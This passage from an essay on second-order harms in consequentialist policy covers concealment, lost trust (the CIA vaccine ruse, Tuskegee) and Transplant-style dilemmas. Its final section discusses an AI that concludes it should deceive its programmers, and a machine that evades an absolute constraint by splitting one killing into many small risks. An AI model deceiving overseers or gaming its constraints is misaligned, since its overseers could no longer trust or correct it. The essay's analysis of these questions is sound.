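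How much harm that hiding would do depends on what happens if OpenAI reports nobody. A would-be killer who tells a therapist his plan might get treatment that stops him. If he tells ChatGPT and the company tells no one, he may get only a refusal and a crisis line number. His silence would then make little difference, because the company wasn't going to act on what he told it. The larger risk seems to be to people frightened by violent thoughts of their own that they would never act on. They are far more numerous, and they may stop asking for help that would have done them good, so it is most worth measuring whether they do.

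### HIV-exposure laws and testing

Many American states have made it a crime for people who know they have HIV to expose a sexual partner to it without telling them first. These laws generally don't apply to people who don't know they are infected. Critics therefore predict that some people at risk will avoid testing. Those who are infected would then be concealing it from themselves as well as their partners, and would go untreated and be more likely to infect others.

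The prediction sounds as plausible as the one about therapists, but it has been hard to confirm. Lee (2014), in *Criminal Law and HIV Testing*, found that people at risk of HIV were no less likely to report having been tested in American states with such laws than in states without them. Lee did find fewer tests where newspapers wrote more about HIV prosecutions. If that link is causal, people respond to the cases they read about rather than to the statute, which fits the idea that the relevant penalty is the one they expect. It may not be causal, since places with more coverage could differ in other ways, such as how much stigma people with HIV face.

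Sweeney, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Association of HIV Diagnosis Rates and Laws Criminalizing HIV Exposure in the United States*, found no association between the laws and states' rates of diagnosis. This is weaker evidence against avoidance of testing than it may appear, because a diagnosis requires both an infection and a test. If a law led to more infections and fewer tests, the diagnosis rate might hardly change.

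Many people may not respond to the laws at all. Burris, Beletsky and colleagues (2007), in *Do Criminal Laws Influence HIV Risk Behavior?*, interviewed 490 people at high risk in Chicago and New York. Illinois had such a law and New York did not. Reported sexual behaviour was much the same in both cities, and much the same whether or not people believed the law required those infected to disclose or to have safer sex. The study was about sex, not testing, but a law that has so little effect on what it forbids probably doesn't frighten many people away from clinics.

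Surveys that ask people directly tend to find a minority who say the laws deter them. In *Prosecution of Non-disclosure of HIV Status* (2018), Kesler, Kaul and colleagues surveyed HIV-negative men who have sex with men at a clinic in Toronto, and 7% said that prosecutions made them less likely to be tested. The researchers modelled a 7% fall in testing and found that new infections would rise by 18.5%. The 7% comes from only a handful of men, who were describing their willingness to be tested rather than what they had done. Because the survey took place at a clinic, it would also have missed anyone too afraid to go there.

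An effect of that size would be easy to miss. Suppose 40% of people at risk take a test each year, and a law reduces this by 7%, to 37.2%. Even if the law had no effect, two surveys of 1,000 people each would differ by at least 2.8 percentage points about one time in five. National surveys are larger, but they compare states that differ in many ways besides their laws. The studies therefore make a large fall in testing unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one that could still matter.

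The inequality also suggests a small effect. Treatment keeps people with HIV alive and healthy, so avoiding a test is very harmful to anyone who is infected. Prosecution is a distant risk that a person can avoid by telling partners. By contrast, a rule to shoot people who report makes the penalty certain and leaves hiding as the only way to escape it.

### When a concealment claim deserves weight

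Almost any penalty gives somebody a reason to hide something, so an opponent of almost any rule can predict that it will lead to concealment. A rule-writer should ask for more than that prediction before she adds a figure for concealment to her estimate of the rule's harm.

She should first check that the people concerned would know about the rule, could hide from it, and would see disclosing as worse than hiding. If they would in fact lose more by hiding, as most people who avoid an HIV test would, she should assume a small effect unless someone has measured a large one. If they would lose much less by hiding, as the infected man would, she should assume a large effect even without a study of that exact policy. No government is likely to run a trial of shooting people who report an infection, so the lack of one is not evidence that people would keep coming forward.

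The claim also needs a reason to think that disclosure would do some good under the best alternative. When people hide from the town's police, the harm is great because the hospital could have isolated them. If the same share of people hid from a company that would have ignored them, there might be almost no harm.

The best evidence comes from measuring disclosure directly, before and after a rule changes, in places that adopted it and similar places that didn't. Hardly any of the studies above do this. Counts of deaths or diagnoses are only indirect evidence of disclosure, and people's accounts of why they hid can show that hiding happened but not how common it was. A study that finds no effect is informative only if it was large enough to detect an effect that would change the decision. In the town, a drop of four percentage points in reporting was enough to change the decision, and few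 surveys could reliably detect a drop that small.

The evidence is too thin to justify a single figure, so a state considering a mandatory duty to warn might assume a range for the second-order effect, from zero to Edwards's 5%. In a state with 800 homicides a year, that is 0 to 40 extra deaths. If warnings would save 60 people a year, the duty reduces harm across the whole range. If they would save 10, it reduces harm only if the true effect is below 1.25%, and the state should find out more about what violent patients do before imposing the duty.

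## Estimating loss of trust

If a town's police shoot infected people who report themselves, an infected man may hide to avoid being shot. A pregnant woman who isn't infected has nothing to hide, but she may give birth at home because she has lost trust in what officials and doctors tell her. If she bleeds to death, her death is a second-order effect of the shootings, but an estimate that covers only concealment would leave it out.

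Loss of trust can also spread from the police to a hospital that had no part in the shootings, and it can last for years after the shootings stop.

Concealment and loss of trust often overlap. Families in West Point who nursed Ebola patients at home during the quarantine were hiding cases, partly because they distrusted the authorities. To avoid counting the same death twice, a rule-writer could count every infected person who fails to report under concealment, and only what other people stop doing under loss of trust.

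### What to estimate

1. Who learns of the act. If officials mean to keep it secret, this includes the chance that it comes out. It also matters whether anyone would gain by spreading the news.
2. How far these people's cooperation falls. It is better to measure something they do, such as having a child vaccinated, than how much trust they say they have.
3. How much harm each lost unit of cooperation causes. A missed vaccination usually does no harm, but a missed operation may be fatal.
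4. How fast cooperation recovers.

Suppose N people who know of the act decide each year whether to cooperate. If k is the fall in the share who do so in the first year, h is the harm from each refusal, and a share r of the remaining loss disappears each year, then

harm from lost trust = N × k × h ÷ r

Dividing the first year's loss by r gives the total loss over all years, because each year's loss is (1 − r) times the loss of the year before.

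In an invented example, detectives pose as vaccination nurses to get into a murderer's house, and catching him saves five lives. Newspapers then report the deception. The region has 20,000 births a year, and 60% of the parents hear the story, so N is 12,000. The share of these parents who vaccinate their babies falls by 10 percentage points, which leaves 1,200 more babies unvaccinated in the first year. If one in every 1,000 of them dies as a result, that is 1.2 deaths.

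| Share of the loss that disappears each year | Total deaths from lost trust |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 24% | 5 |
| 10% | 12 |

The trick saves more lives than it costs if trust recovers quickly, and costs more than it saves if trust recovers slowly. If the same parents also stop taking sick children to the doctor, and this causes another 0.6 deaths in the first year, the break-even rate of recovery rises from 24% to 36%. (The sum leaves out the other people whom unvaccinated children infect.)

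The detectives might reply that they expected to keep the trick secret. If they put the chance of discovery at 50%, they should halve each total. With slow recovery, that still leaves six expected deaths, more than the five lives they saved.

### The CIA's fake vaccination drive

The CIA once used a similar trick. In early 2011 it suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, whose team began giving hepatitis B vaccines in the city. The health workers he hired did not know about the espionage, and it is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the ruse in July.

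The Pakistani Taliban had already been claiming that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They could now point to a real case of vaccinators working for the CIA, and they stepped up their campaign against vaccines.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (*In Vaccines We Trust?*, 2021) estimated the effect from a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on a card. They then compared children born before the news with children born after it, and checked whether vaccination rates changed more in districts where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008. Parents in those districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's messages and to believe them. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between districts and changes that affected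 the whole country equally.

Vaccination fell more where support for Islamist parties was stronger. For each standard deviation of extra support (a measure of how much districts typically vary), the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. In districts near the top of the range of support, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, relative to districts near the bottom. Girls' vaccination against polio fell by about 3 points more than boys', which fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise girls in particular.

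The distrust spread beyond vaccines. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult a formal doctor and more likely to go to spiritualists, homeopaths or chemists. The use of traditional birth attendants also rose, although the number of births in health facilities didn't change.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found evidence against the alternative explanation that vaccinators stopped visiting these districts. In government records, the number of vaccination drives changed no differently there than elsewhere. Their main sample also ends in July 2012, when a campaign of violence began that eventually killed seventy health workers. Each standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 extra polio cases per district a year, roughly double the average. This evidence on disease is weaker, because the only years of data after the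 news are 2011 and 2014, and by 2014 the killings could also have contributed.

The method cannot detect a fall in vaccination that was the same everywhere. However, vaccination hardly changed in the districts with the least Islamist support, so a large uniform fall is unlikely. An official who predicted a single national figure for lost trust would have been wrong almost everywhere, because the loss was concentrated among people who already had some reason to be suspicious.

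It is also hard to separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the ruse widely, yet vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings for news. This suggests that the Taliban's use of the story mattered more than the story alone. The CIA did not write the propaganda, but it could have foreseen that an organisation trying to discredit vaccinators would use proof that some of them were working for spies.

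Vaccination partly recovered among children born after the middle of 2012. Around then, vaccinators began bringing in religious leaders who supported vaccination, and carried religious rulings and videos on their phones to show hesitant parents. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann don't show that these efforts caused the recovery. If they did, r partly depends on what officials do after the damage, and the sum should include the cost of that work.

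### Better clinics before Ebola

Researchers can't ethically destroy people's trust in a hospital to study the effects, but they can try to increase trust in randomly selected places, as a trial in Sierra Leone did shortly before the Ebola epidemic. Researchers randomly divided 254 government clinics into three groups of almost equal size (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020, *Building Resilient Health Systems*).

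- In the community monitoring group, residents and clinic staff met to discuss a scorecard of the clinic's performance. They agreed on a plan to improve it, and met again after one, three and nine months.
- In the awards group, the best and most improved clinics in each district won a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock.
- The comparison group got neither programme.

Neither programme gave clinics extra medicine or equipment. A year later, before anyone in the country had Ebola, people near clinics in either programme were using those clinics more and were more satisfied with their care. Under community monitoring, deaths of children under five were also 38% lower.

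The epidemic arrived in 2014. Christensen and colleagues compared reporting across 160 small areas, each with one clinic from the trial. People in the areas with either programme reported 62% more suspected cases of Ebola than people in the comparison areas. The evidence for an increase was weaker for the awards (p = 0.13) than for community monitoring.

Christensen and colleagues argue that the rise in reports did not simply reflect more Ebola, because reports that turned out negative also rose and they found no change in the share that tests confirmed. In the raw totals, however, tests confirmed 21 of 515 reported cases (4%) in the comparison areas and 248 of 1,530 (16%) in the other areas. Ebola spreads in clusters, so a few bad outbreaks could account for much of that gap without any difference in trust. The rise in negative reports is better evidence that people were more willing to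 come forward, because an outbreak alone is less likely to explain it.

Deaths also seemed to fall. One patient died for every four reported cases in the comparison areas, against one for every seven in the areas with either programme, and about one in ten under community monitoring. But these rates include only people who reported. If four people report and one dies, and then three more people with ordinary fevers report, the rate falls from one in four to one in seven even though nobody has been saved. Extra reporting probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the areas with the programmes had more confirmed Ebola among their reports, which should have raised the death rate.

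Part of the benefit may have come from better care. In the 2021 version, Christensen and colleagues conclude that community monitoring improved both the care and people's opinion of it. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if officials persuaded people to trust clinics that had not improved.

The epidemic also gives a rough value for h. Christensen and colleagues cite estimates that over 90% of Ebola patients in Sierra Leone died if they had no recorded hospital stay, compared with less than 60% of those admitted to treatment or holding centres. At face value, this means each Ebola patient who stays away from hospital adds about 0.3 expected deaths, not counting deaths among the people he infects. The true figure is probably lower, because patients who live long enough to reach a treatment centre are more likely to survive anyway.

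Getting infected people into care also slows the spread. By a rough calculation, the extra reporting reduced the reproduction number (R) by 19%. That would lower an R of 1.2 to 0.97, so a small change in trust can determine whether an outbreak is contained, as a small change in concealment did in the town.

These results may not carry over to countries with better health care. An earlier trial of community monitoring in Uganda also reduced child deaths by a third, but a later trial there found only weak effects. By then child mortality was much lower, so there may have been less for the programme to improve. People may also lose trust more easily than they gain it, in which case the Sierra Leone figures would understate the damage from a betrayal.

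### The Tuskegee study

For forty years, American government doctors observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even though effective treatment was available. The public learned of this in 1972. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker tried to measure how the news affected Black men who had never been part of the study.

"Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men" makes three comparisons at once: older Black men with other groups, the years before 1972 with the years after, and places near Tuskegee with places further away. If the 1972 news of the Tuskegee syphilis study frightened men away from doctors, the change after that year should be largest among older Black men who lived nearby.

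Alsan and Wanamaker found that these men became more distrustful of medicine, saw doctors less often and died earlier. The trade magazine Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported that fewer of them went into hospital but that those who did stayed longer, which suggests that they arrived with more advanced disease. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the 1980 gap between Black and white men.

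This is an enormous effect for one news story, and critics have questioned it. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* doubts that the news would affect men but not women, since Black men and women surely told each other about their fears. In an early draft, Alsan and Wanamaker reported that women and veterans seemed less affected, and suggested that their previous experience of medical care had preserved their trust in doctors. That may be right, but having a baby in hospital doesn't guarantee that a woman will trust doctors later.

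The blog also objects that a circle around Tuskegee covers much the same area as the Deep South, where Black people's health care could have been worse for many reasons. A lasting difference between regions can't explain the result, because the study compares changes over time. The critic would have to point to something that got worse after 1972, for older Black men in particular, and more in the Deep South than elsewhere. A decline in local industries that employed these men might explain the result.

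The estimate could also be too low. Newspapers nationwide reported the story, so Black men living far from Tuskegee may have lost trust as well. Comparing them with men nearby would then miss the loss that both groups shared. Since the estimate could be wrong in either direction, a rule-writer should treat 1.5 years as a rough figure and check whether her decision would change if the true loss were much smaller.

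How long the loss lasts is as uncertain as its size. In Pakistan, vaccination began to recover within about a year. But Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also cite research on French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa, which found that the damage to people's health lasted for generations. In the example of the detectives, such a difference in duration would change the estimate from a few deaths to dozens.

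### Leaders who calculate harm

People may also lose trust in an official before he has harmed anyone, because of how he says he would decide. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Jim Everett and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants read about leaders who took different sides in dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic, then rated how much they trusted each leader or voted for one to handle a charitable donation on behalf of a group.

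Some of the dilemmas were about harming some people to help more, and others were about helping everyone equally. Participants trusted leaders less if those leaders accepted the harm. They trusted leaders more if those leaders wanted to help people impartially, for example by sending medicine wherever it would do the most good instead of keeping it for their own citizens. Both positions are utilitarian, so people distrust someone who might sacrifice them, rather than anyone who adds up consequences.

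A police chief who announces that he will shoot infected people whenever this saves lives should therefore expect to lose some trust, even if the occasion never arises. The experiment doesn't show how much, because rating an imaginary leader carries no risk, while refusing to cooperate with a real one in an epidemic can be dangerous.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found a similar reaction to machines in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% of people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to ride in a car that would protect them. When they rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car on a scale from 0 to 100, the typical answer was 21 if the government required cars to sacrifice passengers to save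 more lives, and 59 if it did not.

Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars would prevent half of them if everybody used one, and the sacrifice rule would save another 50 lives. If drivers switched at the rates in the survey, the cars would prevent 0.59 × 5,000 = 2,950 deaths without the rule and 0.21 × 5,050 ≈ 1,060 with it. Real buyers would not follow their survey answers exactly, but the rule directly saves so few lives that even a small fall in sales would increase total deaths.

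These buyers expected the car to follow the rule, and didn't want to be inside when it did. Better publicity about the car's reliability would therefore not win them back.

Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, thinks that engineers should not design cars around the choice of which group to kill. A car's sensors aren't good enough to establish with certainty that it must hit one group or the other, and a near miss is far more likely. He thinks the car should brake hard, steer to reduce the risk, and never deliberately aim at anyone. It should also learn to avoid such emergencies, for example by slowing down before it enters a narrow street. People could trust a car that visibly followed these rules, and slowing down early would prevent some of the deaths that the sacrifice rule was meant to reduce.

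### Advisers and systems that suspect people

Simon Myers and Jim Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. People trusted moral advice from an AI less than the same kind of advice from a human, and they trusted both AI and human advisers less when the advice was utilitarian. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. An AI that recommends a sacrifice may therefore lose trust, and a single good answer may not restore it.

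*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) suggests another cause of distrust, that people distrust those who distrust them. An organisation that wants to avoid losses from fraud will set its system to reject anyone who looks slightly suspicious. The system then wrongly accuses honest people more often, and they resent it and may come to distrust similar systems. The paper's examples include the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to more than 700 prosecutions of people who ran its branches. The paper is theoretical and gives no figure for k.

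Loss of trust is a cost that an ordinary count of harms can miss. Kuipers describes a system in Michigan that treated any mismatch between a worker's and an employer's records as fraud by the worker, and imposed heavy penalties if the worker didn't answer a letter within ten days. A review of 22,427 of its charges found that 93% were wrong. The immediate harm is the money lost and hardship suffered by about 20,900 people. An estimate of lost trust would also include anyone who heard about them and is afraid to claim benefits after losing a job.

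### Is trust what ethics is for?

Kuipers gives trust a much larger role than one entry in a sum. He argues that the function of ethics is to help a society survive and thrive by getting its members to cooperate.

His argument starts from the fact that people gain by working together. If I spend a day helping to build your barn, and you later help with mine, we both end up better off. But I have to go first, so I will help only if I trust you to return the help. Shared norms create such trust even between strangers, as when drivers trust oncoming traffic to stay on its side of a painted line. On his account, ethics is the set of beliefs a society uses to encourage interactions that leave people better off in total and to discourage those, such as theft, that leave them worse off. A society whose members are trustworthy does better over time, and so do most of its members.

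Kuipers describes this as a form of rule consequentialism in which what counts is whether society survives and thrives, rather than its members' pleasures and pains. Shooting people who report an infection would then be wrong mainly because nobody could safely cooperate with officials who did it. This explains why a betrayal can seem so much worse than its immediate harm.

However, a society can thrive while it treats some of its members terribly. The United States grew much richer during the forty years of the Tuskegee study, and the study depended on doctors and officials who cooperated reliably with each other. If nobody had disclosed the study, it might have done no measurable damage to trust. Kuipers's standard would then give little reason to condemn it, even though the men had a disease that doctors could have treated.

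Kuipers could answer that exploitation is exactly what ethics discourages, and he argues that people who think their society is unfair may turn against it. But a small group of victims who never find out what was done to them can't threaten a whole society. Under a harm-minimising rule, their illness counts even if nobody learns of it. It therefore seems better, when applying such a rule, to value trust for the harm it prevents and to count other harms separately.

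### When losing trust does good

In the formula, h is negative when cooperation hurts the people who cooperate. The men in the Tuskegee study, for example, would have been better off if they had trusted its doctors less. Suppose that a healer's treatment saves one patient in 100 but fatally poisons three. Two fewer people die for every 100 who stop going to him, so a scandal that ruins his reputation reduces harm.

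People can also misplace their trust in an organisation that does a lot of good. Kuipers thinks people are naive to trust that search engines and social networks show them unbiased results and collect only the information they knowingly provide. Someone who learns otherwise might keep using the search engine but share less, protecting her privacy while losing little of the service's usefulness. A rule-writer who counted every fall in trust as a harm would have a reason to keep such facts from her.

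She should ask what people would stop doing, and whether doing it was good for them. People who rightly stop trusting one organisation often stop trusting others. Pakistani parents had good reason to be suspicious of the CIA, but the polio vaccine was still safe, and their children needed it. The White House later announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. That removed a real reason for distrust, which reassurance about the vaccine could not do, but it could help only with parents who believed the announcement.

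## Testing the answer when indirect effects are removed or reversed

A rule-writer who has estimated indirect effects such as concealment and loss of trust can test how much her verdict depends on them by removing or reversing them. Philosophers have often done this with Transplant, where a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others.

### Transplant with the public's reaction removed

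Consequentialists usually oppose the operation because the news would get out and frightened people would stay away from hospitals. In the table, 400 people die from avoiding hospitals if the surgeon operates and the public finds out.

| Chance that the public finds out | Expected deaths if the surgeon operates | Deaths if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 + 400 = 401 | 5 |
| 2% | 1 + 8 = 9 | 5 |
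| 0.5% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 |
| 0% | 1 | 5 |

The verdict changes at 1%, where the expected deaths from lost trust equal the four lives the operation saves overall.

One can also reverse the effect. Suppose people hear about the operation, conclude that they are more likely to need an organ than to be killed for one, and become more willing to go to hospital, which saves another ten lives. Publicity is then a reason for operating. Most people think the operation is wrong in all these versions, so the fear of hospitals can't be their whole reason.

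### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Critics therefore object that indirect effects give the right verdict for the wrong reason. If the killing is wrong because other patients would stay away, the man's death counts only as one against five, and whether killing him is wrong depends on whether others find out. A hospital that opposed such killings only because of the publicity could hide them better instead of stopping them. Similarly, the town's police, having learned that shootings make infected people hide, could shoot people secretly and record the deaths as caused by the disease.

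A consequentialist can reply that secrecy is never assured, since a nurse may talk or a pathologist may notice something. The surgeon must also consider that most people who convince themselves a murder would do good are mistaken. With 400 deaths at stake, he would have to be 99% sure of keeping the secret, and it is hard to see how he could be.

This is good advice for real surgeons, but it doesn't answer the objection. Kamm (2024) explains that such cases seem artificial because philosophers construct them, like scientific experiments, to tell theories apart. Someone who drops a feather in a vacuum wants to know how gravity acts without air, so it is irrelevant that real rooms contain air. If the theory permits the killing whenever secrecy is good enough, that is a reasonable objection to the theory, even if secrecy is never good enough in practice.

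Consequentialists also reply that people formed their intuition in a world where secrets usually come out. In that world, killing an innocent person almost always does more harm than good, and a strong aversion to it prevents more deaths than a habit of looking for exceptions. We would therefore feel the aversion even in the secret case, where its usual justification is missing. This explanation weakens the intuition as evidence. But the conviction that five deaths are worse than one also has a causal history, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason to give it up.

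The rival views also have awkward cases. Suppose killing the man would provide organs for a million people. Someone who says the surgeon still must not do it has to accept a million deaths, and someone who says he may has to explain where between five and a million the answer changes. This makes it harder to reject consequentialism outright, though it doesn't make the original killing seem any more acceptable.

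### Williams on remote effects

*Utilitarianism* is a 1973 book in which J. J. C. Smart defends the theory and Bernard Williams attacks it. Williams complains that people hold guesses about remote effects to a lower standard when the guesses support "the respectable moral answer". His example is the claim that telling one lie makes the whole world less inclined to tell the truth. Nobody would accept a guess that weak as a reason for killing someone. A utilitarian could reply that we should presume in favour of conventional morality, but Williams thinks this is scarcely a utilitarian answer unless utilitarians have already stopped judging each act by its own consequences.

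He then examines two effects. The first is that the surgeon might feel guilty for the rest of his life. If the operation was otherwise for the best, then by utilitarian standards the surgeon did nothing wrong and his guilt is a mistake. It would be odd if his mistaken belief that the act was wrong made it wrong. The guilt is still unpleasant, but it is one man's feeling and must be weighed against four lives.

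The other effect is precedent. Williams argues that an act which is really for the best can set a harmful precedent only if people copy it in different circumstances without noticing the relevant difference. Anyone who copies it in circumstances that are relevantly the same will also be acting for the best. He accepts that such confusion is real and that utilitarians should count it, but they have to ask who would actually hear of the act and be influenced by it.

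His argument covers people who copy the surgeon, but not people who are afraid of him. A patient who stays at home after hearing about the killing isn't treating it as a precedent, and needn't be confused about anything. The same is true of an infected man who hides because the police shot his neighbour. Fear of this kind is often easier to predict than imitation, and researchers have measured it, for example in Pakistan after the CIA's vaccination ruse. Williams's complaint about low standards applies to claims about concealment and loss of trust only when those claims lack evidence.

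### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick had addressed the problem of secrecy a century earlier in *The Methods of Ethics*. He separates exceptions that everyone could know about from those that work only if few people make them.

His example of a public exception is lying about how you voted in a secret ballot. Lies normally do harm by misleading someone and by making people trust each other less. Here, misleading the questioner is useful, and if everybody stops believing what people say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret. This reverses the usual second-order effect, and the result is simply a more detailed rule about lying, which a utilitarian would be happy for everyone to follow.

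Other exceptions are acceptable only if they are rare. An army marching over a bridge might break it, but that doesn't show that one traveller does any damage. Sidgwick gives the example of celibacy, which is harmless in a few people because most others will want to marry whatever anyone says about it. Lying is different, since most people are honest largely because they believe lying is wrong, and that belief would fade if everybody agreed that people may lie whenever they like. An individual can therefore rely on other people's honesty only as long as they don't learn that he considers himself exempt.

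Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do something secretly, or recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to do so openly. He thinks such cases are rare, because a conscientious person can seldom be sure that his example will do no harm. He also sees a utilitarian reason for the common view that secrecy can't make a bad act good, since public disapproval can't restrain people who have learned to hide what they do. He therefore thinks that the doctrine of secret exceptions, which he published, "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

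### Publishing a defence of secrecy

Cholbi's *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020) calls a theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it or use it in their decisions. Williams mocked Sidgwick's version as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend it in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010).

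*Singer and the Noble Lie*, a critical post on the blog Bet On It, quotes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's version of Transplant. A surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient whose organs would save four other people. She is confident that she can cure him, but nobody would suspect anything if he died on the table. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that she ought to kill him. They think this seems unacceptable because killing him is one of the rare acts that are right only if the person doing them can expect perfect secrecy, and they would not recommend it to others. In their view, we can therefore accept consequentialism and still feel disapproval of some of what it implies.

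Even if nobody discovers a killing, patients can still find out that surgeons hold this view. In an invented example, surgeons who accept it perform 1,000 brain operations a year and secretly kill five patients, each of whose organs save four people, for a net saving of 15 lives. If 30 patients then refuse operations that would have reduced their risk of dying by 50 percentage points, about 15 of them die, which cancels the saving. Their fear would be out of proportion, since the risk of being killed is only 0.5%, but frightened people can't be relied on to weigh that risk against the benefit of the operation. The surgeons would therefore have to conceal their moral views as well as the killings.

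Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), argues that moral rules must be suitable to be "widely known and explicitly recognized". People should be able to teach them to children, act on them, and use them to justify themselves to others. He points out that act consequentialists judge blame and punishment by their consequences, like every other act. The surgeon might therefore be right to kill her patient, and a court might be equally right to imprison her for it. It is hard to see how she could then defend herself to the court, since she did what morality required and the judges are doing the same.

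Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual arguments for requiring moral rules to be public fail. If rules should be public only because public rules do less harm, that reason doesn't rule out a perfectly secret exception that does no harm. Ruling it out requires some other reason for publicity, perhaps that people are entitled to know the rules by which others treat them.

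An official trying to minimise harm has less need to settle this than a philosopher does. A surgeon acting alone might keep a secret for life, but a health department has to write down its rules and train people to follow them, so it should assume patients will read them.

### The infected man as an innocent threat

Unlike the healthy man in Transplant, who endangers nobody, the infected man is a danger to everyone he meets, although he has done nothing wrong. Philosophers call such a person an innocent threat. In a classic example, a villain throws a man at someone else, who may die from the impact.

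Suppose the town's police could shoot the infected man in perfect secrecy. If they count the whole chain of infection, then under the rule they should shoot him. Some of the usual objections to Transplant don't apply. The surgeon uses the healthy man for his organs, whereas the police get nothing from the infected man's body and only want to stop him infecting people. Kamm similarly rejects a comparison between isolating patients and diverting a runaway trolley towards a bystander, because the bystander wasn't threatening anyone.

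Kamm thinks that an innocent threat has more responsibility to avoid harming people than those people have to avoid being harmed. For instance, someone with epilepsy should take precautions against hitting others during a seizure, even if the others could protect themselves as easily or slightly more easily. A plain harm-minimising rule doesn't give the threat this extra responsibility. If either the infected man or his neighbour could stop an infection by wearing a mask, and it would bother them equally, either could wear it under the rule, while Kamm would ask the infected man to.

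His duty has a limit, though. Kamm holds that the hurled man should swerve into a wall if this will break his leg, but need not if it will kill him. Other people may impose more on him than he has a duty to impose on himself, and he may then resist, even if he remains a danger to them. In the town, this suggests that the infected man must go into hospital but need not report to police who will shoot him. He might be within his rights to hide from them, even though the people he infects are just as ill.

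His freedom to walk about also doesn't depend on endangering anybody, since he would have it even if the streets were empty. Killing him to stop him therefore takes away much more than he gains by being a threat. Kamm contrasts him with someone kept alive by being attached to another person's body without her consent, who would lose only the life the attachment gave him.

An infected person can lose his innocence by learning that he is infected and refusing to take easy precautions. But the shooting policy targets people who report themselves, and they have done what anyone could reasonably ask of them. The people he endangers should also accept some burden, such as wearing masks, before anyone does something terrible to him. When a hospital is available, Kamm's approach gives strong reasons against shooting him that hold even if nobody finds out. At the polar station, where there is no other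 way to stop him, it might permit his companions to kill him, but it would also permit him to fight back.

### Distrusting one's own case for killing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, gives a different argument against killing in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thinks humans evolved to seize power in the sincere belief that they are doing it for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for their own. A person's feeling that he should break the rules for the good of the group is therefore weak evidence that breaking them would help the group. Yudkowsky compares this to running on corrupted hardware, and recommends rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe".

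This can be sensible even for someone who cares only about consequences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Out of 100,000 emergencies, killing an innocent person would minimise harm in 100. Officials recognise 90 of these, but they persuade themselves to kill in 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 mistakes. Only about 4% of their killings are then justified. If each justified killing saves four lives overall and each mistake loses one, the officials save 360 people and lose 1,998. A complete ban would do better if fewer than 20% of the killings were justified.

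The argument gets weaker as the stakes rise. In the story of the man carrying Ebola to a village, shooting him saves 119 people. If every justified killing saved that many, officials would do more good than harm even if fewer than 1% of their killings were justified. But officials who want to kill someone then have a motive to believe that many lives are at stake, so they may also make mistakes more often. An official could try to correct for this bias, but he would have to estimate it using judgement he has reason to distrust.

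A philosopher may stipulate that a killing will certainly save five lives. Yudkowsky considers the reply that no human could know this, but calls it a dodge because people may be forced to make such choices. Every legal system, for example, accepts that some innocent people will go to prison so that it can catch the guilty, even if nobody states how many.

### Whether the argument extends to machines

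Yudkowsky doesn't extend the argument to well-designed AI systems, because he regards the tendency to be corrupted by power as a biological adaptation that would not appear in a machine by accident. If such a system concluded that it should sacrifice one person to save five, after counting the effects on everyone who heard about it, he would not take that as a sign of a fault. He makes an exception for systems still under construction, and thinks one that concludes it should deceive its programmers should shut down, because a fault in its goals is the more likely explanation.

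*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) applies similar reasoning to finished systems. Suppose an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people. Either this is what we should want, or the system has the wrong goals. Before learning what it wants, we would have thought wrong goals far more likely, so we should still think so afterwards. This justifies distrust even if machines have no lust for power, because they can go wrong in ways of their own. Machines that learn from human writing might also pick up human habits of self-justification.

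Barrington therefore recommends absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they might do. Because almost any act might kill somebody, he proposes calculating how seriously each option is expected to violate a duty, rounding that figure, and comparing the options' other consequences only if the rounded figures are equal. If we round expected killings to the nearest 0.01, driving to a supermarket counts as zero and is permitted when it is useful. Deliberately shooting the infected man counts as one, and no benefit can justify it as long as another option rounds to zero. A machine could evade the constraint by splitting one killing into many tiny risks, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely once it has already taken some of these risks.

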